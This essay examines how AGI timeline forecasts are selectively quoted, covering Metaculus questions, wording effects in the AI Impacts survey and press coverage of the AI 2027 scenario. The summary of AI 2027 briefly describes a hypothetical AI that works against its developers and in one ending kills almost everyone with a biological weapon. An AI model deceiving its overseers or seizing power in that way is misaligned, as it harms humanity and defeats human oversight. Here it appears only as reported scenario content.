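Some Manifold users worry more about the general question. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles it won't deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator will decide this, and had in mind a rigid system that meets the criteria but can't develop truly new abilities for itself. Only a handful of people had traded, for very little play money, so the figure shows little more than that the doubt exists.

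Even careful writers can treat questions with overlapping criteria as the same. 80,000 Hours also reports that 33 superforecasters in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, and it states that the tournament used the same definition as Metaculus. But according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's criteria were stricter than the weak question's and looser than the general question's, since they included only some of the general question's tests. If so, the superforecasters would presumably have given a later date for the general question, and the gap between them and the Metaculus forecasters was wider than 80,000 Hours suggests.

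### "AGI 2027"

The "AGI 2027" prediction in the State of AI Report gives no criteria for deciding whether AGI has arrived. The report's other eight predictions are much more specific, so people would know what to look for, though they might disagree over details. For example, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents. It also predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the underlying model.

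Anyone checking the prediction "AGI 2027" would first have to decide what counts as AGI. A system that passed the weak question's tests next summer would qualify under that question's definition. Under LEAP's definition, it would also have to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and under the general question's, it would have to build the model car. The prediction doesn't specify whether the system must be on sale or merely exist in a laboratory, or who would decide that it qualified. It also gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether Nathan Benaich, who writes the report, is nearly certain of AGI in 2027 or is making a bold guess.

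The deadline is unclear too. The report is due to assess its predictions in 2027, and recent editions have come out in October. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, Benaich could mark the prediction as a miss with more than two months of the year left, or leave it open.

Earlier verdicts suggest that "AGI 2027" could easily be graded a partial success. The report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. A 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives was marked as partly right, with the comment that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". A 2025 prediction that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" was also graded a partial success, because people did not broadly agree on how significant the reported discoveries were. The more generous of the report's two success rates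 counts a partial success as half a hit.

One of the other predictions is that an autonomous team of AI systems, choosing its own research agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models when given equal time and computing power. This prediction would be more useful for judging how close AGI is, because it describes a contest that the AI could lose, although someone would still have to choose the humans and judge the results.

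A journalist who writes that the *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 has quoted it accurately, and the prediction gives no other date to omit. An honest account would add that the prediction doesn't define AGI. Otherwise, readers may take it as independent support for the weak question's median of September 2027, though the two may be about different events.

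## Choosing the survey wording: all tasks or all occupations

Metaculus's weak and general questions list different tests, so forecasters understandably give them different dates. More surprisingly, the all-tasks and all-occupations questions in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 describe almost the same event, yet their median dates, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart. A writer can quote either date correctly, but the two leave readers with opposite impressions.

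### One survey, two questions

AI Impacts invited researchers to take the survey if they had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. About 18,500 invitations reached a working address, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. AI Impacts offered participants $50 each and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to take part.

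The survey software chose at random which questions each person saw, and nobody answered both the all-tasks and the all-occupations question. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same opinions, so the gap between their dates comes from the difference in what AI Impacts asked them.

| | All-tasks question | All-occupations question |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | For any occupation, people could build machines "to carry out the task better and more cheaply" |
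| Told to assume that science continues undisrupted | Yes | No |
| Asked about particular occupations first | No | Yes |
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% date | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2116 |

Both definitions limit the question to feasibility and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The all-occupations definition even refers to an occupation as a "task".

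If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The all-occupations date should therefore be the same as the all-tasks date or a little earlier. Instead it is much later, and this was not a fluke of one survey. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and about 75 years in 2016. (For 2016, Grace and colleagues give the all-occupations date as 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table.)

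### Asking for a year or a probability

The dates also depended on whether AI Impacts asked people for years or for probabilities. For the all-tasks question, the 50% date was 2040 (17 years away) among people asked for years and 2057 (34 years away) among people asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in their earlier surveys and don't know which format is more accurate.

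Adamczewski also lists the answers as people typed them, before any curve-fitting or averaging:

| Median answer | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (2043) | 70 (2093) |
| Chance within 20 years (by 2043) | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period asked about | 50% within 40 years (by 2063) | 10% within 50 years (by 2073) |

The gap between tasks and occupations is therefore present in the raw answers, but the exact date of 2116 depends on the statistical method. People who gave probabilities for all occupations did so only for years up to 2073, and their median probability for that year was only 10%. The rest of each person's forecast comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

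The 10% date for all occupations, 2037, is also less representative than it looks. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median answer was a 0% chance within ten years and a 2% chance within twenty. The averaged curve reaches 10% as early as 2037 because a minority gave much higher probabilities.

### Why the two dates might differ

Grace and colleagues say plainly that they don't know what accounts for the gap, though they suggest several possibilities.

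The 69-year gap between the two dates may be purely an effect of wording. If the two questions describe the same event, people with a settled view of the future would have given similar dates. "Full automation of labour" may sound more drastic than "high-level machine intelligence", and so more distant. These respondents were easily swayed, since their answers also changed depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability, even though the event was the same. But that change of format moved the all-tasks date by 17 years, so an effect of that size would leave most of the gap unexplained.

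Another suggested explanation is that the respondents expected a disruption. Only people who got the all-tasks question were told to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". A researcher who feared a world war or a collapse in funding could have ignored that risk if asked about tasks but allowed for it if asked about occupations.

Fear of disruption would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. When Adamczewski reran the original analysis, the chance that machines could do every occupation reached 20% in 2051. By then, the chance that they could do every task, assuming undisrupted science, had passed 50%. If disruption alone explains the difference, the respondents as a group must have thought there was at least a 60% chance of one by 2051, and a higher chance if they believed full automation could still happen by then despite it. Nothing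 else in the survey suggests that they were so gloomy. This explanation also assumes that they read the instructions closely enough to notice that the question about occupations didn't tell them to assume undisrupted science.

The questions that came first may have mattered more. Before the all-occupations question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. The most common category they named was computing and mathematics, which includes their own work. Someone who has just written that machines won't match the best managers for 80 years can hardly say that machines will match everyone in 25. Respondents who were asked about all tasks did not have to think of the hardest case first.

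Finally, the respondents may have seen a real difference between tasks and jobs. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They also suggest that others may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually have replaced everyone. Neither suggestion is in the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025. People may also think of a task as narrow and well specified, whereas many jobs involve working out what needs doing.

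Some of the other answers fit this explanation. Respondents gave even odds that by 2042 AI could take a one-sentence research question, run a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. But they expected the occupations of AI researcher and surgeon to become automatable later than 2050. Both dates are later than the date for "every task", which ought to include everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. This suggests that many of those who answered about every task weren't picturing literally every task, though nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the different questions.

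Adamczewski also found that the all-occupations forecasts for 2080 and 2100 fall into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The all-tasks forecasts never divide so sharply. People may have understood the all-occupations question in two different ways, or they may have understood it the same way and disagreed.

These explanations can all be partly true. AI Impacts could separate them by adding the missing instruction to the all-occupations question for some respondents and dropping the list of occupations for others. Without such an experiment, the best guess is that the list and the different meanings of "task" and "occupation" explain most of the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

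### Headlines from one survey

An editor with only these results could run any of the following headlines, and a fact-checker would have to pass them all.

| Headline | What a reader wouldn't learn |
|---|---|
| "AI researchers see 10% chance of machines beating us at every task by 2027" | The even-odds date is 20 years later |
| "One-in-ten chance that machines could do every job by 2037" | The median researcher who supplied probabilities gave this a 2% chance by 2043 |
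| "Asked to name a year, AI researchers give even odds on machines mastering every task by 2040" | Researchers who supplied probabilities instead gave a date of 2057 |
| "AI has even chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2047" | For every occupation, the date is 2116 |
| "Even odds of machines that can do every job must wait until 2116" | For every task, the date is 2047 |

The headlines for 2027 and 2037 include a probability, so a careful reader could guess that the even-odds date is later. A reader of the 2047 headline would find it much harder to guess that there was a second question, because nothing about "every task" suggests that "every job" would give a different answer.

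Adamczewski gives two more dates that could be quoted selectively. His preferred method, which gives the two questions equal weight, produces a combined median of 2073. Under the original method, the chance that machines could do every occupation reaches 80% in 2843.

A headline could include both medians by saying "AI could match us at every task by 2047, or every job by 2116". This would puzzle readers because the result itself is puzzling.

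### Which date people quote

People mostly quote 2047, the all-tasks date. Adamczewski looked at the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing the January 2024 preprint, 20 works in all. Of the seven that gave a date from at least one of the two questions, six gave only the all-tasks date and one gave both. The six include a philosophy article about catastrophic risk and an economics paper about interest rates.

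There are only seven cases, and Adamczewski describes the exercise as brief. But they are fairly clear examples of selective quotation, at least where the writer gave no hint of a second result. Both dates come from the same survey, and the preprint's abstract gives 2116 only two sentences after 2047, so anyone who read the abstract saw both. A reader who learned that the same group of researchers had also produced a date of 2116 would surely be less confident about 2047.

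The writers may have had innocent reasons. "Every task" sounds more like AGI than "every occupation" and comes first in the abstract. An economist who needs one number for a model will probably take the first suitable one. The year 2116 may also have looked like a mistake.

The first headlines about the survey, in January 2024, were mostly variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That article mentions neither the 2047 forecast nor the 2116 one.

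The dates became the main story later, when the journal published the results. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and commerce, ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, which gives one date without a probability. The article supplies the 50% and also reports 2116, but it wrongly presents that later date as evidence of a long lag between technical feasibility and changes in society. Both questions were about feasibility. The mistake is easy to make, because slow adoption would explain the gap between two otherwise inconsistent answers, and some respondents may have made it too. The article therefore gives readers both dates but no reason to doubt 2047.

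Examples of 2116 quoted on its own are much harder to find. In online discussion, it tends to appear beside 2047, as a reason to distrust early dates. People who want to argue that AGI is far away can also use the combined forecast. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post, quotes Adamczewski's results and offers a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert does. The title is fair in that most people who had heard of the survey had probably heard only 2047, but the claim that experts' timelines are longer depends on accepting his way of combining the two questions.

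Quoting 2047 alone doesn't show that writers wanted AGI to look close. In 2024, a date 23 years away was hardly alarming compared with AI companies' forecasts, and a writer could equally have quoted it to reassure people.

### Old answers in a new journal

The researchers answered the survey in October 2023. Grace and colleagues released the preprint three months later, but the journal version came out in October 2025. Such delays are common in academic publishing, and the journal abstract opens with the survey date.

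PYMNTS reported that researchers had released the survey "this month". The journal article did come out that month, but PYMNTS didn't mention that the survey answers were two years old, so a reader would naturally have assumed they showed what AI researchers thought in late 2025.

In October 2023, a 10% chance by 2027 referred to an event about four years away. Someone who saw the forecast in late 2025 and thought it was new would place the event about two years away, and would think the researchers were more worried than they were. The effect on the 2047 date could be the reverse. Grace and colleagues note in the journal article that the Metaculus median for the general question moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. If AI researchers changed their minds in the same direction, by late 2025 they would have given a date earlier than 2047, and the old figure made AGI look further away than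 they believed at that point.

By then AI Impacts had newer answers from its 2024 round, but Katja Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* of 31 October 2025. PYMNTS could have given the date of the older results it had, though it can't be blamed for leaving out results that nobody had published.

Leaving out a survey's date misleads readers in a similar way to leaving out a second forecast, and it is just as easy to fix, in this case by adding "in October 2023". The problem is likely to recur in academic writing, where people cite articles by year of publication. "Grace et al., 2025" will make the answers look two years more recent than they are to anyone who doesn't open the article.

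### Do the answers carry any information?

The same group of researchers gave both 2047 and 2116, depending on the wording, so perhaps the survey can't help us predict when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues partly agree, writing that even the combined answers may not be an accurate guide when seemingly unimportant changes of wording have large effects.

Most respondents also hadn't given the subject much thought. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and AI Impacts estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". He mainly meant the questions on extinction, but respondents probably took no more care over the dates.

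Inaccurate forecasts can still be useful. An AI researcher may understand the limits of current systems well but be bad at turning that knowledge into a number of years. The survey's wording would then greatly affect the date, even though the researcher's judgement of current systems was sound. A researcher might answer "20 years" to mean that a few important pieces are missing, or "100 years" to mean that nobody knows where to start.

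On both questions, the averaged forecast gives machines at least a 10% chance of matching people by 2037 and doesn't reach 80% before 2100. A government that planned on AGI being impossible before 2040, or nearly certain by 2050, would contradict both sets of answers. This range is much vaguer than "2047", but it's about as much as the survey can support.

The gap should also make people wary of comparing this survey with others. If a change of wording can move the median by 69 years, a ten-year difference between two surveys that asked different questions may not reflect any difference in what respondents believe. Comparisons between rounds of the same survey are safer, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost unchanged.

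### Is one wording good enough to quote alone?

Someone who quotes only 2047 could reply that the all-tasks question is better. More than twice as many people answered it, and its result has changed less between rounds and is closer to other forecasts. Grace and colleagues compare their results with several judgement-based forecasts whose medians run from 2031 to 2060, and 2116 is far outside that range.

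Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, which allows a rough check on the two forecasts. If each area continued at the same speed, the median one would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the all-tasks forecast of 24 years than to the all-occupations forecast of 93. But nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before AI as a whole does, so this only weakly supports the all-tasks forecast.

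There is also a case for the all-occupations question. Respondents answered it after thinking about real jobs, including one they considered especially hard to automate, which may have made them more realistic. They also didn't have to assume that nothing would disrupt science, so their answers are closer to a forecast of what will happen. And if most respondents took "task" to mean something narrow, the all-tasks date is for machines that still couldn't do an AI researcher's job, which few people would call AGI.

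If there is room for only one question, the all-tasks question is probably the better one to quote, mainly because so much of the 2116 figure depends on extending curves past the years that people were asked about. This is a reason to put 2047 first, but it doesn't justify leaving out 2116. The arguments for 2047 are uncertain enough that readers should be able to weigh them, which they can't do without knowing about both figures. The phrase "2047, or 2116 when the question was about occupations" is enough to tell them.

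Adamczewski prefers a single combined forecast. He argues that one result will always spread further than the rest, and that publishing two separately makes it easier for readers to choose whichever fits their preconceptions. He recommends giving two points from the combined forecast, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of the median.

A range is better than a single year, but nobody in the survey answered the combined question, and weighting tasks and occupations equally is as much a choice as picking one of them. The combined forecast also hides how easily the answer changes with the question, which is the most useful thing a reader could learn from the two dates.

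## Choosing the point on the distribution: how AI 2027 was reported

After choosing a question and a forecaster, a writer still has to choose which date from the forecast to quote. The best-documented case of confusing two such dates is the reporting of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025). They set their scenario in 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Some readers took 2027 for the year by which the authors thought AGI would probably have arrived, which made AGI look closer than the authors believed. In January 2026, several news outlets used 2027 as the starting point for measuring a change in the authors' forecast, which made AGI seem to be receding faster than the authors believed.

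### What the authors expected in April 2025

AI 2027, a scenario published on 3 April 2025, tells its story month by month. Early in 2027, AI systems come close to automating all the coding at a leading AI company, which makes research much faster. After employees notice signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing China, the AI soon becomes superintelligent (much better than the best people at every cognitive task), and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and humanity survives.

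*AI 2027* defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its modal year for AGI was 2027, but lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had a median of 2028 and Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". He suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

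The team hadn't planned this mismatch. When they started the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, and it moved to 2028 only two months before publication. In the comments on the blog post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo explained that they had considered moving the whole story about a year later but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time without really changing the implications.

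A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely year is a natural choice. But a story made only of likely events can be an odd guide to the future, as Lifland told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years.

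A modal year has a similar weakness. It can be quite unlikely itself (the imaginary forecaster gave hers only a 10% chance), and it doesn't show how much probability lies in later decades. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both still had a most likely year of around 2028 or 2029, so anyone who knew only those years would have thought they agreed, although their medians were about four years apart.

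### A title with a year in it

The name "AI 2027" contains a year but no probability, so people who hear it will naturally guess that its authors expect AGI in 2027. The foreword did little to correct that impression. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal, though they also described it as one of many possible futures. They distinguished the mode from the median only in a footnote, where they wrote that their median timeline to AGI was "somewhat longer" than the scenario's.

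Even a reader who found the footnote wouldn't have learned Kokotajlo's median, because the research supplement gave medians only for Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote it. Kokotajlo had posted his own elsewhere and explained the difference between median and mode to the journalist Kevin Roose. Still, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, though clearly well researched, said that he had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo replied that he had moved it before publication.

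One critic of the title "AI 2027" argued that extra disclaimers would have been useless, because a detailed story backed by pages of research looks far more certain than its authors are. The same critic worried that if nothing dramatic has happened by 2028, people may stop listening to warnings about AI altogether. Another critic suggested that a name like "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore, and thought that even this range was too narrow.

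Lifland agreed that the worry about 2028 was reasonable, and that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer or moved the story later. Kokotajlo said the team had chosen the name with the help of a survey, and that "AI 2027" wasn't his first choice. Looking back, he thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Neither had expected the year to attract so much attention. Lifland told Filan that the scenario's reception was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that the name had helped to focus people on the date. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction by taking seriously the idea that AGI could come soon.

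One defender argued that the title hardly matters. If AI has clearly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody will criticize the authors for the name, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. That may be right about their reputation, but it doesn't help someone who heard the name in 2025 and wanted to know how soon to expect AGI.

People who read the scenario with its footnotes had fair notice that 2027 was an early date. But many people saw only the title, which was selective in the way a newspaper headline is when it gives one true date and omits others that are equally relevant. Although a short title has no room for a probability distribution, this one could have left out the year.

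### "Delays timeline": the coverage of January 2026

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". At the end of December, their team, the AI Futures Project, published a new forecasting model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their old model did. Most of the change came from better modelling, and less from new evidence.

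News outlets reported the revised forecast as a delay to the end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror said it would reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The trade site TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027".

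The team replied later in January with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They criticized the articles in The Guardian and the Daily Mirror, as well as coverage in The Washington Post, the business magazine Inc and The Independent (*AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*), and identified three faults.

#### Treating 2027 as a confident prediction

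The AI Futures Project says that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied the authors had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Lifland must have given it a much lower chance.

The Inc article by Sheridan (2026), *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, goes furthest. Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". This is wrong. Kokotajlo made no such prediction, and people survive until 2030 even in the scenario's darker ending. The authors also didn't think extinction was certain if AI with goals of its own took control. Lifland told Filan that he put the chance of extinction in that case below 50%, and that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

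#### Comparing a modal year with a later median

The team's second complaint is a better example of how accurate figures can mislead. They wrote that four of the outlets (all but Inc) had compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, and that The Washington Post had also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

The Independent correctly described 2027 as "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding. It then reported that the new model put this in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, without saying that these weren't most likely years. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which should have prompted the newspaper to ask how much longer. The Independent presented that remark as an explanation of the December update, but Kokotajlo had made it in November.

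Measuring how far the authors changed their minds requires comparing each author's earlier and later forecasts at the same point on the distribution. The dates here are all for AGI.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year | 2027 | Around 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
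| Kokotajlo's old modal year and Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | About 7½ years |

Kokotajlo's median therefore moved by about two and a half years, if we treat "2028" as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does. He didn't give a month, so the change could be anywhere from about two to three years. Lifland gave a rougher figure of two years in the interview with Filan.

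The last row of the table deliberately mixes different measures and forecasters to show how the errors add up. One year of the apparent delay comes from switching from a mode to a median, and about four come from switching from Kokotajlo to Lifland. Only the remaining two and a half years come from a change of mind. The newspapers' dates were for superintelligence, so this breakdown doesn't apply to them exactly, but the gap between 2027 and 2034 is of similar size and probably has similar causes.

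The Independent also reported "about a three-year delay" in the same sentence as the 2034 date. Three years is close to the real change in Kokotajlo's median, but the figure was probably the lower end of the range in the team's announcement. Readers who subtracted 2027 from 2034 would have got seven years.

#### Attributing Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo

The new model has a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions. When the articles appeared, the site opened with results based on Lifland's assumptions. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had implied that the results reflected Kokotajlo's views.

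The complaint seems a little harsh on The Independent, which attributed the 2034 date to the group's modelling and separately gave Kokotajlo's own estimate as "around 2030". It applies much better to Inc, where Sheridan wrote, "Now, Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034", although the team didn't list Inc under this fault.

The 2034 date came from running the model once with every assumption set to Lifland's median value, so strictly speaking it wasn't his forecast either. The AI Futures Project notes that this can give a quite different date from the median of many runs in which the assumptions vary. The dates differ because AI has to pass through several stages, any of which could take far longer than expected. A long delay in at least one stage is more likely than a long delay in any particular stage, so the median for the whole process is later than adding up the stages'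 medians would suggest. Lifland told Filan, for example, that his median dates for automated coding and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months.

Lifland also adjusts the model's results for factors it leaves out. He told Filan that his personal median for superintelligence was probably 2036. So the date Inc attributed to Kokotajlo, which came from Lifland's settings, was not even Lifland's considered view.

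Readers of these articles would also have been surprised to learn that, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By April, when the AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median had moved about a year and a half earlier again.

### Who corrected what

The AI Futures Project admitted that comparing its old and new forecasts on the same measure had been "tricky", because the team hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. The November note in the foreword gave journalists fair warning about the mode but didn't include the medians. The team also changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings. The page had already identified the results as Lifland's, but Lifland told Filan that it made sense to show Kokotajlo's because he was better known.

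The AI Futures Project could also have admitted that its December announcement blurred the model's output with its makers' own beliefs. The announcement put the three-to-five-year delay in the opening paragraph and later described it as a shift in "our median", but Lifland's personal median had moved only from 2030 to mid-2032, and for a slightly easier milestone. A reporter in a hurry could hardly be expected to separate the model's output from what its makers believed.

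It is less clear whether the outlets corrected anything. The Independent's article had no correction note on 29 January 2026, and the team's own account, later updated with a link to newer forecasts, doesn't mention an amendment by any of the five. Inc could have corrected its article just by replacing Kokotajlo's name with a reference to the model, while The Independent would have had to add a sentence giving the old median.

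### The case for leading with the 10% date

There is a good argument that the early date, despite the trouble it seems to cause, is the one people most need. Passing laws, protecting AI companies from theft and learning to control the systems all take years, and this work has to be finished before AGI arrives. If being caught unprepared could be catastrophic, a 10% chance of AGI by that date is enough reason to start. On this view, the 10% date should be in the headline and the median can come in a later paragraph.

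The AI Futures Project similarly holds that people should be ready for AGI to be built soon because it might be. Lifland told Filan he thought scenarios in which AI improves more slowly after it automates coding were plausible but less pressing, because "we can do stuff about them later". People will have time to make up for today's neglect if AGI comes late, but not if it comes early.

Some kinds of preparation plausibly take years. The AI 2027 team tried to write a hopeful ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to make advanced AI safe, but found it very hard to think of realistic politics that would allow it. That suggests governments shouldn't rely on buying time at the last minute, though it is only the experience of a few writers who already thought the matter urgent. Other work may be better done later, because detailed rules for a technology that nobody has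 built could easily address the wrong dangers.

The choice of 10% is harder to defend, because no single early date is right for every decision. On a simple calculation, a precaution is worth taking if the chance it will be needed, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, is greater than its cost. At a 10% chance, the harm prevented has to be more than ten times the cost, and at 2%, more than fifty times. Requiring AI companies to report serious accidents is cheap, so a 2% chance might justify it. Halting AI research for a decade would be so expensive that some governments would hesitate even at 50%.

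For planning, the useful figure is often the chance that AGI arrives before the work is done. Suppose a government needs four years to prepare. If it starts at the beginning of 2027, it will finish at the end of 2030, by which time the imaginary forecaster gives a 29% chance that AGI has already arrived. If it waits until the beginning of 2031, it will finish at the end of 2034, by which time she gives a 47% chance. The delay makes the government 18 percentage points more likely to be too late, which is a strong reason to start early. This calculation uses neither her 10% date of 2028 nor her median of 2035.

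Early dates are also less reliable than they appear. In a survey, a small minority can determine the 10% date, as happened with the all-occupations question. An individual forecaster's 10% date depends heavily on judgement about unusual cases. In December 2025, Lifland's dates for automated coding were mid-2027 for a 10% chance, mid-2032 for 50% and 2085 for 90%. He reached them by adjusting the model's results, partly by intuition.

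Leading with early dates also damages campaigners' credibility. If forecasters are well calibrated, a date by which they give AGI a 10% chance of arriving will pass without it nine times out of ten. Campaigners who lead with such dates will therefore usually seem wrong, at least to anyone who took the date as a prediction. Critics have the same worry about 2028, and it applies even when the warning was justified.

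A different defence of early dates is based on how people behave. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that most people outside AI safety and governance are "underreacting, not overreacting", and that people who change their plans in response to the scenario are acting more sensibly than most. If so, an alarming date may push people towards the right amount of concern.

A reader who sees "2027" without a probability might finally take AI seriously, but might also overreact and give up a degree or stop saving for retirement. A writer who picks a date to offset the public's complacency would have to know how complacent each reader was. It is safer to tell readers the odds and argue openly that the odds are worth worrying about.

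### Is the probability enough?

The argument supports leading with an early date when the subject is preparation, provided the date's probability is stated with it. "One-in-ten chance of AGI by 2028" is alarming enough for most purposes, and it makes clear that AGI is unlikely by then.

A 10% date alone doesn't tell readers what the rest of the forecast looks like. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, the all-tasks question has a 10% date of 2027 and a median of 2047. The imaginary forecaster has a 10% date of 2028 and a median of 2035. Someone who saw only the two 10% dates would think that the survey's respondents expected AGI slightly sooner than she does, although their median is 12 years later than hers.

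A headline can leave out the median because it gives readers the odds, and they can see that the later dates are missing. An article should include the median if the reporter knows it. Without it, readers can't tell whether the forecaster thinks AGI is likely within ten years or within a hundred, and many would plan differently in the two cases.

The probability also has to be in the same sentence as the date, and "could" or "as soon as" can't replace it. A footnote isn't enough because people repeat the date without the footnote, as happened with AI 2027.

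When reporting a modal year, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, it is best to include the chance that it arrives by the end of that year, because readers can mistake "most likely" for "likely". This chance would have fit in the subtitle of "AI 2027", though not in the name itself. Alexander gave the right information when he called it "an 80th percentile fast scenario", but few newspaper readers would know what that meant. They would have more easily understood "about one chance in five of happening this fast".

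## Choosing the period of comparison: one year's change presented as a trend

Forecasters revise their dates for AGI, and a revision often gets more attention than the date itself. Anyone who reports a revision has to choose a starting point and an end point. When a forecast has moved in both directions, some choices make AGI seem to be approaching quickly and others make it seem to be receding, even though every figure is correct. The choice is selective if the writer leaves out forecasts that would change this impression and doesn't mention that they exist.

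### Thirteen years in fourteen months

In the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022, the all-tasks median was 2060 and the all-occupations median was 2164. Fourteen months later, the medians were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues also report the results of the 2016 survey, which make these changes look less like a steady trend.

| Survey | All-tasks median | Change | All-occupations median | Change |
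|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | | 2136 | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 1 year earlier | 2164 | 28 years later |
| 2023 | 2047 | 13 years earlier | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The researchers' all-tasks median moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out during those fourteen months, and 80,000 Hours takes the change as a sign that ChatGPT's success surprised AI researchers as much as everyone else.

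One year's change doesn't establish a trend. If the all-tasks median had kept moving at its 2022–23 pace, it would have matched the current date in late 2025, and researchers would have had to conclude that machines could already do every task. At the 2016–22 pace, the two dates would match in the mid-2050s.

For the all-occupations question, even the direction of the change depends on which years are compared. A writer who compared only the first two surveys could have reported that experts were becoming more doubtful about full automation, while one who compared only the last two could have reported the opposite. Over all seven years, the median forecast moved 20 years earlier, less than half the change in the final year.

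The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many participants as the one before, partly because AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two. If authors from the four new venues expected AGI sooner, the medians could have moved without anybody changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues, NeurIPS and ICML. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the new venues don't explain the change.

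Chance is also an unlikely explanation, so researchers very probably did change their minds between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who gave years for set probabilities. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one for all tasks would appear in about one in 10,000 pairs of surveys, and a difference as large as the one for all occupations in about one in 190.

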